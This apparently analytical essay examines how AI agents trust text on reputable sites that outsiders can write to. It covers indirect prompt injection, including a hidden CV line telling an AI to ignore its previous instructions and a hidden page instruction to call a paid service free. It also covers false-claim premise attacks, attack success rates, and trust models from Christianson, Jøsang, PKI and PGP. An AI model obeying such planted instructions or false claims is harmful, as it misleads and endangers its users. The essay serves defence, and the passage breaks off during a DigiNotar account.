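# When AI agents rely on trusted sources that outsiders can write to

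## What AI agents read and who can write to it

An AI agent is an AI model that reads material, calls tools and takes actions for a user. When asked to book a hotel, compare two antivirus programs or add a component to a piece of software, it searches for information, opens some of the results and acts on what it finds. Much of that material is on reputable sites, such as Wikipedia, GitHub or a software maker's own manual. Outsiders wrote some of the text on those sites, and the sites' operators may never have read it.

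*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. They show that the page fetches AI assistants make to answer people's questions grew more than fifteenfold over 2025.

### From a request to an action

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is ordinary software that the model can call, such as a web search, a page reader or a command line. In the loop described in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the agent's developer writes a system prompt that lists the tools and sets rules of behaviour, and the user's request follows it. The agent's software sends both to the model, which returns either a final answer or a call to a tool. If the model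 calls a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the task is complete. The accumulated text is called the context, and it is the model's entire input at each step.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for a library that manages database connections. The agent searches a package registry, a public catalogue such as npm or PyPI from which programmers install software components by name. It reads a few descriptions, opens the documentation of the most likely candidate and runs the install command. By then its context holds the developer's rules, the programmer's request, descriptions by several publishers and a manual page. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for the tool its Claude models use to read web pages, describes much the same sequence for the open web: search, select the most promising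 results, fetch their full text and analyse it. Each fetch returns the page's address, title, text and retrieval time, with no field for who wrote the text.

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 real coding sessions and found 3,033 occasions on which an agent searched, read or wrote documentation among a project's own files. Instruction files for agents and the agents' own working notes accounted for 60.5% of these, and reference manuals for programming interfaces for 1.3%. The logs did not cover websites, but *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined requests from nine coding agents and six assistant services to a live documentation site. An agent made one or two requests where a human visitor would click through several pages, so it often sees very little of the site around the page it uses. If an agent copies a sentence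 from a stranger's page into its working notes, it can later read that sentence as its own writing.

Language models don't keep commands and data apart the way conventional software does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares them with databases. A programmer can pass a customer's name to a database as a marked parameter, and the database will then never run it as a command, whatever the customer typed. A language model has no equivalent protection. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, which can include both the user's request and a stranger's web page. David C grants that developers can make attacks harder by putting tags around outside material or training models to give it less authority, but thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever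 fix the problem as completely as programmers fixed it in databases.

### Instructions and false claims

In prompt injection, someone exploits that gap by placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

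Definitions of prompt injection differ slightly. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* requires the attack to come from a third party, neither the user nor the AI. The glossary entry *prompt injection* from NIST, the US standards agency, requires only that untrusted input be combined with a prompt from a more trusted party, which would also cover a user who types the attack in directly. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses one term for attacks by third parties and by users. Sites that outsiders can write to create a risk of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves text where the agent will read it and never interacts with the agent directly.

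AI agents can read text on a web page that human visitors can't see. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, made a fake council page about bin collections and planted six instructions in it, five of them invisible on screen. Two never reached the model because they were in an HTML comment and an image description. The other four arrived as ordinary page text, because the software that extracts text from a page ignores styling that hides it. A person saw only a subscription price of £52, while the model also received an instruction, a few lines down, to tell the user it was free. Criminals have tried this on live sites too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

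Models have become harder to manipulate. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early attacks could be as simple as adding direct instructions for visiting AI systems to a Wikipedia article, and that models often obeyed. Attackers now write text that resembles ordinary office correspondence, and one such email from 2025 worked half the time in testing. Choi and colleagues found that planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against the strongest agent defences they tried. However, jeybird248's *We Need a Same-Origin Policy for AI Agents* quotes higher figures from Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.6, now an older model. In one test of an agent operating a screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt, and 57.1% over 200 attempts even with safeguards on. The rate over repeated attempts matters because someone who writes on a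 popular public page gets many of them.

A false claim can mislead an AI system without giving it any instructions. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) trace the advice to an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. The joke's writer was not trying to command an AI system and probably wasn't thinking of one. As designed, the system found text that matched the question and passed on its substance.

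In a premise attack, somebody plants a false claim, without any instruction, to lead an agent to a particular choice. The term comes from *Standing, Not Truth* by Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026). In their example, a publisher writes in its own package's description that a rival package is frozen and that its own is the maintained successor. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) also separates instructions from factual claims in its experiments, using each of five hiding places on a page for an instruction in one version and a factual claim in another.

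Which defences can work depends on whether the text gives the agent orders or states facts. A filter can look for sentences that give orders to an AI, because few legitimate pages contain any, though this is harder with software documentation, much of which consists of commands for the reader to run. The filter can't remove every statement of fact, because the agent is reading the page to find facts. OpenAI concedes that detecting the more developed attacks is as hard for this kind of filter as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

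### Where outsiders can write

A writable source is a reputable source in which outsiders can add or change some of the text. The part that a given outsider can change is a write surface. An attacker can use a write surface without breaking into anything. Choi and colleagues assume that the agent, its tools and the websites are all honest and work as designed, and that the attacker only posts a review or a comment, or sends an email.

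Zhang and colleagues divide platforms into "open-edit" ones such as Wikipedia, where a visitor can change existing text, and "append-only" ones such as Reddit, where a visitor can only add new text. Agents also read several other surfaces, and for each it helps to know who must approve an outsider's text before it goes live.

| What the outsider can do | Everyday example | Who has to agree first |
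|---|---|---|
| Edit existing text | A reader changes a sentence in a Wikipedia article about a medicine | Usually nobody; other editors can reverse it later |
| Add text | A guest posts a hotel review on a booking site | Usually nobody; a moderator may remove it later |
| Publish an entry of one's own | A programmer uploads a package to npm and writes its description | Usually nobody, as long as the programmer has an account |
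| Propose text for a maintainer to merge | A user sends a correction to a library's installation guide | The maintainer |
| Claim a name nobody owns | Someone registers a misspelling of a shop's web address | Only the company that sells the address |
| Raise a page's search rank | A plumber rewrites the firm's page so that it comes up first for "burst pipe" | Nobody; the search engine's ranking system decides |

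A wiki edit looks like the rest of the article, but a comment usually appears under a user name, so a person viewing the page can discount the comment. Registries go further by tying each entry to an account, so one publisher cannot change another's entry. However, an agent comparing the two entries will read both descriptions together.

Merging is the only surface in the table where someone responsible for the source reads the text before it goes live. That review protects readers of the finished guide, but not an agent that opens the proposal itself. An agent reviewing a stranger's pull request (a proposed change to a project) has to read it. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of UT Austin course slides, lists pull requests among the untrusted content agents meet, along with issue reports, README files and the code of other people's packages.

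Names and search rank differ from the rest of the group because the outsider writes nothing on the trusted site. A false name exploits trust in a real one. Anthropic warns developers about web addresses that replace the Latin "a" in "amazon.com" with a Cyrillic letter. The fake address looks identical to the real one but leads to a different site, and it can get past a list of approved addresses. Search rank affects whether an agent reads a page, and businesses pay to improve it. Zhang and colleagues put the search optimisation industry at more than $80 billion a year. An outsider can also avoid that expense by commenting on a page that already ranks well. User-generated content, meaning text that a platform's users post, made up roughly a fifth of the pages that the open research agents in Zhang and colleagues' study retrieved.

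### Four parties behind one page

When people say "the source", they may mean any of four parties. The host runs the site. The author wrote the sentence in question. The selector chose the page, and is usually a search engine followed by the agent, which picks from the search results. The channel is the software that fetched the page, converted it to plain text, perhaps stored it, and put it into the agent's context. Provenance is the record of where a piece of text came from, who wrote it and what it passed through.

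For example, the official manual of a database library, on the maker's own website, has a page about setting a time limit on connections, with a comment thread at the bottom. A commenter has written that the setting stopped working in the latest version and that a separate package now does the job. A programmer's agent searches for the setting and fetches this page, which is the top result.

The library's maker hosts the thread, and it has earned trust on two counts. It presumably knows how its own library works, and its website reliably records which account posted which comment. Hosting the thread does not mean the maker vouches for what commenters write. Choi and colleagues make the same distinction within a single comment, where the service fills in the author's name and the commenter fills in everything else.

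The maker's staff wrote the manual, but the comment could have come from an experienced user, a confused one, or the publisher of the other package. The comment may well be right, because manuals go out of date and users are often the first to notice. An agent that ignored every comment would sometimes install the wrong package.

The search engine's ranking is some evidence that the page is relevant to the question, but very little evidence about whether the setting still works. The search engine may even have returned the page because the comment happened to contain the programmer's words.

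Even when nobody acts in bad faith, an agent may miss part of a page or read an old version of it. Chen and colleagues served test pages containing unique codes to commercial AI search services and checked which codes the services returned. No service read content that appears only when a browser runs the page's scripts, so an agent would not see the comments on a site that loads them that way. xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of a page and could miss a correction at the end of a very long discussion. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused stored copies, and their answers could reflect an old version of a page for 30 minutes to more than a day. An agent may therefore still read a false comment hours after a moderator deletes it.

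More information about who wrote a text can get lost inside the agent. Anthropic describes helper agents that work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. A helper that reads the manual page might report that "the documentation recommends" the other package, without mentioning that the recommendation came from a commenter.

The author is the easiest of the four to lose. Louck and colleagues point out that a package catalogue links every entry to its publisher, but that this link is lost once the entry's text reaches the agent. As noted above, a fetched web page arrives with its address but no author, so the host's name is the agent's only information about who is behind the page.

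jeybird248 observes that people who open a web page know a comment section is not medical advice, and suggests that agents need something like the same-origin policy, the rule by which browsers keep code from one site away from another site's data. The analogy is a good one for keeping sites apart. It gives no help inside a site, because the manual and the comment share an address. So what may an agent infer, from the good name of a host, about one particular sentence it finds there?

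## Whether trust passes along a chain

An agent treats trust as transitive when it believes a comment because a respected site hosts it. Trust is transitive if, whenever A trusts B and B trusts C, A also trusts C, or at least may do so. In the example of the database manual, A is the programmer's agent, B is the library's maker and C is the commenter.

Recent work on computer models of trust accepts that trust can pass along a chain under certain conditions. *LLM4Trust* (2026), for instance, lists "conditional transitivity" and dependence on context among the properties of trust. Critics in computer security have objected since the 1990s to the stronger claim that trust always passes along a chain.

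### Trust without consent

In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) object to "unintensional transitivity", in which B can add to A's trust assumptions without A's explicit consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. The spelling comes from logic, where a statement is intensional if its truth depends on how someone thinks of a thing, not only on which thing it is. For example, Alice may trust an online trader under one name and distrust the same trader under another because she doesn't know they are the same person. Christianson and Harbison argue that unintensional transitivity makes it very hard for A to limit trust to chosen parties. They add that people who think they have proved such transitivity usually rely on implausible logical assumptions or confuse trust with another relation that is transitive.

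The assumption that trust passes along a chain is common in working systems. Herald, Clarke and Christianson, in *A non-transitive trust model for key distribution*, find it in both PKI and PGP, two established ways of distributing cryptographic keys.

Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, renames the problem "promiscuous transitivity" and distinguishes it from the milder claim that when A trusts B and B trusts C, A can come to trust C, for example after an introduction. In the promiscuous version, A's trust in C follows automatically, as a matter of logic. Suppose Alice trusts Bob, and Bob decides to trust Rob, whom Alice believes to be a thief. Alice would then trust Rob too, and if Bob keeps his decision private, she may not find out until it is too late. If trust worked this way, the library's maker could open a comment thread and thereby make visiting agents trust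 every account holder, and nobody would have to tell the agents' users.

Reliance passes along a chain, which may be why people expect trust to do the same. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol, whether she knows it or not. But she can rely on Carol without trusting her if she can check the result. In Christianson's example, Bob issues a security certificate for Alice's software after Carol has run the required tests. The tests are public, so Alice can run them herself. A coding agent is sometimes in the same position. If a comment says that a timeout setting no longer works, the agent can try the setting in the latest version. It then relies on the commenter for the idea of testing the setting but doesn't have to trust the commenter about whether it works.

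Christianson also builds a proof of promiscuous transitivity to find out where it fails. In his model, Alice trusts Bob about some matter if she believes anything she thinks Bob has said about it. Suppose Alice trusts Bob and believes that he trusts Carol, and Carol has told Alice something. According to the proof, Bob would believe what Carol said if he knew about it. Alice considers Bob competent, so she should believe whatever he would believe, and therefore she should believe Carol.

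The proof never uses the assumption that Bob is honest, which is a sign that something is wrong. The mistake is that Alice knows what Carol said to *her*, but not what Carol would have said to Bob. Christianson gives a case in which the difference matters. Carol holds a back-up copy of Bob's cryptographic key and has to destroy it in an emergency while Bob is offline. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain long number. Bob understands this to mean that Carol has destroyed the key. Alice, who took the message literally, now has a false belief about Bob's key, although Bob has told her nothing and Carol has done what Bob trusted her to do.

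Ordinary web text can mislead in the same way without any secret arrangement. Regular users of a forum may know that one member posts jokes and still be right to trust that member on serious questions. An agent that reads one of the jokes lacks this context, as Google's system did with the advice about glue on pizza.

### Functional and referral trust

It can still be reasonable to take a friend's advice about a mechanic. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) sets out conditions under which trust can pass from one person to the next. Each trust relationship has a scope, meaning the purpose it applies to. If Alice trusts Bob as a babysitter and Bob trusts Eric as a mechanic, it doesn't follow that Alice should trust Eric with her child or her car.

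Jøsang then divides trust within a single scope into two kinds. Functional trust is trust that a party is right about a given matter or does the job well. Referral trust is trust in a party's judgement about whom else to trust on that matter. For example, Alice may think Bob is bad at repairing cars but still trust him to know a good mechanic.

For Alice to have functional trust in Eric, the last link in the chain must be functional trust and every earlier link must be referral trust. If Bob knows no mechanics but sends Alice to Claire, who uses Eric, Alice needs referral trust in Bob, Bob needs referral trust in Claire, and Claire needs functional trust in Eric. The scope of the last link must also fall within the scope of every earlier one. If Alice trusts Bob to recommend a general mechanic, she can also trust him to recommend someone to change a wheel, but trusting him only to recommend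 someone to change a wheel doesn't cover recommending someone to repair an engine.

Bob must also tell Alice that he trusts Eric, which Jøsang calls a recommendation. Jøsang prefers that Bob pass on Claire's recommendation unaltered rather than an opinion he has derived from it, because hearsay repeated as first-hand judgement can circulate in loops. A helper agent makes this mistake when it reports a commenter's remark as "the documentation recommends".

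In the database example, the agent has good grounds for functional trust in the library's maker about the library. A chain stops at its first functional link, so this trust does not extend to the commenter. To trust the commenter, the agent would need referral trust in the maker as a judge of commenters, and the maker would need to have recommended this one, which hosting the thread does not do.

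Jøsang's conditions rule out many bad chains, but a chain can meet all of them and still fail. In another of Christianson's examples, Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage, and Bob recommends Carol's because she has always serviced his car superbly. The links are of the right kinds, they concern the same matter, and Bob is honest. But Alice gets a worse deal than Bob did. Carol served him so well because she fancies him, so his experience, though real, was a poor guide to how she treats other customers.

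### Combining the links

Trust is rarely complete, so researchers have proposed formulas for how much remains at the end of a chain. The simplest formula multiplies the trust scores of the links, so four links with a score of 0.95 each give 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. If the scores are probabilities and the links fail independently, this is the chance that all four hold.

A second rule gives the chain the score of its weakest link, here 0.95. As a probability, that is the highest possible chance that all four links hold, and it is correct only if they all fail on the same occasions. If no two ever fail together, the chance drops to 0.80, close to the product. The weakest-link rule makes more sense for grades such as "reliable" or "weak", which can't be multiplied. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) uses both rules for skills, the add-on packages that extend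 what an agent can do. It caps a skill's score at that of its least trusted dependency, direct or indirect, and lowers it further by multiplication.

Both rules use a single number, so they can't distinguish a source known to be wrong half the time from one nobody knows anything about. Jøsang's subjective logic can, because it splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives the rule for discounting an adviser's opinion. Alice multiplies Bob's belief and disbelief by her belief in Bob, and the rest becomes uncertainty. If her opinion of Bob is 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty, and Bob's opinion of a mechanic is 0.9 belief and 0.1 uncertainty, she ends up with 0.72 belief and 0.28 uncertainty about the mechanic. Her disbelief in Bob becomes uncertainty about the mechanic,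 which is sensible because a bad adviser's praise isn't evidence that a mechanic is bad.

Subjective logic turns an opinion into a probability by adding part of the uncertainty to the belief. The base rate, which is how likely the statement would be with no evidence, determines how much is added. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) restates a later version of Jøsang's rule, which discounts by the adviser's resulting probability rather than by belief alone. The paper applies the rule to an AI system that plans by imagining a series of future states, and treats each imagined step as an adviser in a chain. In its example, trust stays at 1 for two steps, falls to 0.61 at the third and is 0.37 from the fourth onwards. The later steps are sound in themselves, but doubt from the earlier steps carries over to them.

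*NostrAgent* (2026), a design for giving AI agents identities without a central authority, is much stricter about distance. It multiplies the scores along a chain, halves the result once for every link, and ignores chains of more than four links. The table compares a chain of four links that each score 0.95 with one whose first three links score 0.95 and whose last is an unknown commenter. For the rules that need a number, the commenter gets 0.5.

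| Rule | Four links at 0.95 | Unknown commenter at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Weakest link | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Subjective logic, as in the mechanic example | 0.81 belief, 0.19 uncertainty | 0 belief, 1 uncertainty |
| *NostrAgent*, single chain | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The same four links score anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95, depending on the rule. Arithmetic can't settle which score is right, because a score means different things under different rules. The halving that produces *NostrAgent*'s 0.05, for example, is better understood as a policy of giving little weight to distant acquaintances than as a way to estimate the probability that something is true.

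Subjective logic gives the most useful answer for the unknown commenter. However much the agent trusts the host, it has no belief and complete uncertainty about the comment, so its only estimate is the base rate for comments of that kind. The 0.43 and 0.50 in the other rows come from the made-up value of 0.5.

### Grading the transmitters

Muslim scholars worked on long chains of testimony centuries before computer scientists did. After the Prophet Muhammad died in 632, reports of what he had said, known as hadith, passed from person to person and picked up errors and fabrications. Scholars attached to each report the full list of people who had transmitted it, and kept biographical records of each transmitter's integrity and precision. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) adapts this method to AI systems that build up a store of knowledge. Its "narrators" are the original source, the software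 that extracts the source's text, and the models that rewrite it.

Raja's system gives a chain the grade of its worst narrator. If the record of any step is missing, the system grades the claim "weak" at best. Independent chains that agree can raise a grade within limits, and a separate check compares each claim's content with what the system already holds. The system grades narrators separately for each subject, since a model that is accurate about dates may be poor at equations. Raja also distinguishes steps that can only lose or corrupt information, such as extracting or summarising text, from steps in which a broadly trained model synthesises new text. Later steps cannot recover a sentence that the extraction software dropped, but a model doing synthesis may fix an earlier error or introduce a new one.

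To test the system, Raja extracted 20,000 claims from physics textbooks and simulated passing them through narrators with known fault rates, introducing errors such as swapped digits and flipped signs. The system graded the narrators on 30% of the claims and was tested on the other 14,001. It quarantined 4,057 of these, including every claim that had passed through a narrator it had rejected, a result all but guaranteed by its rule of quarantining such claims. The rejected narrator had a fault rate of only 15%, so most of the quarantined claims were probably sound.

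The grading itself went less well. The system worked out suitable grades for three of the four narrators but not for the worst one, an old text extractor with an 18% fault rate. Raja says this extractor handled too few of the claims used for grading. That is hard to reconcile with the described set-up, which assigned extractors to claims uniformly at random and should have given the old one plenty.

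A comparison with a simpler system was inconclusive. Raja's system passed no corrupted claims to users, but it could pass on only 4.8% of all claims, because its content check mostly compared words and couldn't evaluate most real sentences. The simpler system passed on far more claims, with errors in about 15% or 16% of them, and it chose claims by a confidence score unrelated to the faults.

A commenter on the database manual would be an ungraded narrator. Under Raja's rules, the system could pass on the comment with a caveat if the comment agreed with existing knowledge, and would hold it for review if the system couldn't check it. If the page-reading tool had dropped the commenter's name, the chain would have a gap and the comment would automatically be rated "weak". That rating seems right for a stranger's advice to change packages, but applying the rule strictly would downgrade much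 of the web. The experiment also didn't test deliberate attacks, because its faults were random and an attacker would choose a narrator with a good grade.

### From a site's reputation to one sentence

Agents and their developers seldom calculate trust scores for each link. More often they rely on an informal argument with four steps:

1. The site is reputable.
2. So its pages are reliable.
3. So this sentence is reliable.
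4. So the agent may act on it.

The opening premise is often true but incomplete, because a reputation, like trust, applies only to particular things. GitHub, for example, is known for storing code and tracking changes to it, not for the accuracy of strangers' comments.

There is some support for trusting a page because it is on a trusted site. Jøsang cites a 2001 study by Tadelis, which found that members of a group inherit a starting reputation from it. Patients reasonably expect a doctor they have never met to be competent if the doctor works at a good hospital. But the hospital chose its doctors and can dismiss them. If anybody can join a group by opening an account, a dishonest newcomer gains the group's good reputation with almost no effort.

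The argument does the most harm when it moves from trusting a site's pages to trusting a particular sentence on one of them. Suppose an attacker has planted false claims on 10 of a site's 10,000 pages. A random page is 99.9% likely to be free of them, and an agent that reads five random pages has about a 0.5% chance of meeting one. But neither agents nor attackers pick pages at random. Suppose the 10 pages are the ones agents read most and together receive 30% of all their visits. If each visit is independent, an agent that reads five pages has an 83% chance of opening at least one of the 10, even though 99.9% of the site's pages are still clean. The agent's risk depends on the share of visits that go to poisoned pages, and the attacker has some control over that share.

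Finding such pages takes little skill. Zhang and colleagues describe how an attacker can run many related queries through an ordinary search engine and note which pages with user-written content keep coming up. The attacker's text may not last as long on busy pages, because more readers might report a false comment, but it only has to last until the agents have read it.

The average can mislead even if the attacker places the false claims at random. Suppose that only 20 of the 10,000 pages advise readers to replace the library with a little-known package, and that the attacker wrote the advice on 10 of those. The site as a whole is as reliable as before, but a sentence giving that advice has an even chance of being the attacker's. An agent that reads such a sentence should ask how often sentences like it are honest, and the site's overall record is of very little use in estimating that.

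Even a reliable sentence may not be reliable enough to act on. Jøsang separates reliability trust, an estimate of how likely something is to hold, from decision trust, a willingness to depend on it in a given situation. A person would sensibly refuse to climb down an old, worn rope from a third-floor window in a fire drill, but would use the same rope in a real fire. When an agent repeats a comment to the programmer, the risk is small, but installing a package on the programmer's computer can be very risky. If a sentence is 99.9% likely to be right, acting on it is worthwhile on average only when the loss from a wrong sentence is less than 999 times the gain from a right one. Installing software that steals a company's passwords could easily cause a loss more than 999 times the value of the few minutes' work saved.

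Even if the sentence is true, the agent still needs permission to act on it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) holds that passing authority along a chain is "not inherently unsafe", but finds that agent systems often fail to narrow it at each step. Permission to read one page should not let an agent submit forms, and a helper asked for a summary should not inherit the right to change files. The programmer has to give permission to install a package, however trustworthy the manual is.

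### Why agents still need inherited trust

An agent that accepted nothing on anyone else's recommendation would get very little done. It has no personal experience of the library's maker, so it relies on its training, its user or a search engine for the maker's good reputation. Jøsang observes that personal experience usually carries more weight than referrals, but people who lack it often have to rely on referrals. Christianson, despite his objections to transitivity, agrees that "We cannot do without trust online", because Alice can't complete her transaction without making some trust assumptions. He wants systems to require as few of these as possible, and to let users track the risks they are taking and choose among them.

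Checking everything isn't an attractive alternative. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), a set of experiments on how AI agents treat one another, concludes that a requirement for maximal checking "is not a safety policy". The four most capable models it tested learned to stop verifying a partner that had proved reliable, which the paper counts as appropriate delegation. The two smaller models mostly did not. This is a fair argument for trusting a partner with a record, but a new account on a comment thread has no record. As Christianson points out, an attacker whom Alice has learned to distrust can also come back under another name.

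Alfano gives a fuller defence of inherited trust in *The Topology of Communities of Trust*. He calls trusting someone through an intermediary "vicarious trust", and it requires trusting the intermediary's judgement of people as well as their own work. He argues that if someone you trust trusts a third person, you have a reason to trust that person too, though other reasons can outweigh it. People who are good at something tend to be better than average at judging who else is good at it, and someone who wishes you well is unlikely to send you to a person they expect to betray you.

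Both of Alfano's reasons depend on the intermediary having formed a view of the third person. A maintainer who reads a stranger's correction to an installation guide and merges it has judged the correction, so an agent has some reason to rely on the new text. The host of an open comment thread has usually formed no view of the commenter, so there is no judgment for the agent to rely on. On Alfano's account, vicarious trust should also survive direct acquaintance, which gives a way to check whether it was there to begin with. People who tell a friend secrets will stop if they learn that the friend repeats everything to a sibling they distrust. A programmer who learned that the advice to change packages came from a day-old account rather than the library's maker would probably want the agent to stop before installing anything.

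## What certificates and the web of trust vouch for

The programmer would change course after learning who wrote the advice, so software that could establish who is behind a text would help. Cryptographers solved part of this problem decades ago. Websites prove their identity with certificates from central authorities. Users of PGP, an encryption program Phil Zimmermann developed in the early 1990s, vouch for one another in a "web of trust". Both systems pass trust along chains, and attackers have exploited both.

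### Certificates for websites

Public-key cryptography gives each party two matching keys, which are in effect very long numbers. The party keeps one, the private key, secret and can give the other, the public key, to anyone. It can use the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message. Nobody has a practical way to produce such a signature without the private key.

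A signature shows which key somebody used, but not who that person is. An attacker can generate a pair of keys in a second and claim that they belong to GitHub. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name, such as github.com, and the organisation that signs it is a certificate authority. Websites get and use certificates as follows:

1. The site's operator generates a pair of keys and asks an authority for a certificate in the site's name.
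2. The authority checks that the applicant controls that name, for example by asking for a particular file to appear on the site.
3. The authority signs a certificate containing the name and the public key.
4. When a browser connects, the site sends the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
5. The browser checks the name, the expiry date and the authority's signature.

For the last step, the browser relies on a list of "root" authorities supplied by its maker. A root usually signs certificates for intermediate authorities, which sign certificates for sites. The browser follows the signatures back to a root on its list. In Jøsang's terms, the browser has referral trust in the root as a judge of intermediates, and functional trust in the intermediate only to vouch for which key belongs to which name.

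Aas (2015) explains in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that the basic kind of certificate only ties a key to a domain and carries no information about the site's content, safety or owner. Aas runs the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that had often been asked how it would avoid giving certificates to fraudulent sites. He replied that authorities are badly placed to police content, because a site can change much faster than an authority can issue or revoke certificates, and one page may be dangerous while the rest are fine. Let's Encrypt at first refused certificates to sites on Google's list of dangerous ones, but it dropped the check in January 2019.

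A stricter kind of certificate, called Extended Validation, also identifies the legal entity that controls the site. The rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers. Its *EV Guidelines 2.0.4*, in force since August 2026, disclaims any assurance that the entity is "trustworthy, honest, or reputable in its business dealings", or even that it is actively in business. The rules also list helping to establish a company's legitimacy and helping the police among the certificate's purposes. These positions are compatible because a customer who knows a company's registered name can sue it more easily after a fraud but has little protection beforehand.

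### PGP's web of trust

PGP has no official list of authorities. According to Sequoia PGP's *OpenPGP Web of Trust* (2022), a draft specification, PGP's designers had in mind grassroots activists who might not want to trust a central authority. Each user starts from their own key, checks the keys of people they know, often face to face, and signs the genuine ones. Other people can then use those signatures to identify strangers.

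GnuPG, a widely used free program that follows the PGP standard, separates the validity of a key from trust in its owner. As GnuPG's handbook defines the terms, a key is valid for Alice if she has enough evidence that it belongs to the person named on it. Owner trust is her opinion of how carefully that person checks other people's keys before signing them, so it is a form of referral trust. She can set it to unknown, none, marginal or full, and GnuPG keeps her choice private.

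By default, GnuPG treats a key as valid if it meets two conditions. First, it must have a signature from Alice herself, from one valid key whose owner she trusts fully, or from three valid keys whose owners she trusts marginally. Second, the path of signatures from the key back to Alice's own must be no longer than five steps. Alice can change both signature thresholds and the maximum path length.

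Goutte-Gattat (2017) wrote a GnuPG test that illustrates the rule with a small graph. Alice has signed Bobby's key. Bobby has signed the keys of Carol, David and Frank, and each of those three has signed Grace's. The table shows what happens as Alice changes one setting after another.

| Alice's latest change | Keys of Carol, David and Frank | Grace's key |
|---|---|---|
| None (she has only signed Bobby's key) | Unknown | Not evaluated |
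| Trusts Bobby fully | Valid | Unknown |
| Trusts Carol and David marginally | Valid | Marginally valid |
| Trusts Frank marginally | Valid | Valid |
| Cuts the maximum path to two steps | Valid | Not evaluated |

When Alice decides to trust Bobby, his signature makes Carol's key valid, but Carol's signature does not yet make Grace's key valid. Alice has to decide for herself whether Carol checks keys carefully, and Bobby's opinion of Carol has no effect. This partly provides the explicit consent that Christianson and Harbison asked for. The website system is looser, because a root authority can appoint an intermediate without asking the people whose browsers will then accept the intermediate's certificates.

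Giving consent this often is hard work, and according to GnuPG's wiki, most people don't want to maintain these settings. The wiki also describes the web of trust as effectively useless without them, because GnuPG will then accept only keys the user has signed.

The rule of three marginal signers also depends on the signers being separate people. If each has a 10% chance of signing a given false key, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three sign it is 0.1%. If one person holds all three keys, the chance is 10%. In the mailing-list exchange *How to find and verify a trust path?*, Jägenstedt (2013) suggested giving marginal trust to every key in the world and requiring some number of signers, so that an attacker would have to deceive that many people. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a PGP developer, objected that one person can hold many keys. Researchers use the term Sybil attack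 for one party posing as many independent ones to gain weight in a reputation system. GnuPG's rule resists such attacks only because Alice chooses whose signatures count.

### A genuine sender and a false statement

When GnuPG reports that Grace's key is valid, Alice knows that a message with Grace's signature came from Grace, but Grace may still be lying or mistaken. Even full owner trust measures only how well Grace checks keys, so Alice can't use it to judge whether the message is true.

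A website's certificate is even less help with a comment, because it doesn't identify the commenter. *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, a post by Hansen on GitHub, describes a 2019 attack on PGP's public directories of keys, and readers have commented below it. One recommends leaving PGP for a newer encryption tool. Another thinks GnuPG's developers could easily have solved the problem by revoking compromised keys and cutting off the affected servers. Hansen, who helps maintain GnuPG's documentation, replies that the servers run software from a separate project.

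A browser that opens this page makes one secure connection, with one certificate, for the post and all the comments. The certificate is good evidence that GitHub's server sent the page and that nobody altered it on the way. The user names beside the comments come from GitHub's records, so the reader has to trust GitHub separately to get those right. An agent can't learn from the certificate or the user names whether the newer tool is good, or that the confident proposal about GnuPG rests on a misunderstanding.

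### DigiNotar, 2011

Certificates can also fail at their own narrow purpose. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and government services, and browsers around the world trusted it. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) worked for Fox-IT, the security firm that DigiNotar called in after the attack became public, and their report *Black Tulip* reconstructs how an intruder took over DigiNotar's systems.

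The intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network that held its certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate for google.com and its subdomains. Somebody posted that certificate publicly on 28 August, and by then attackers had been using it for weeks to impersonate Google.

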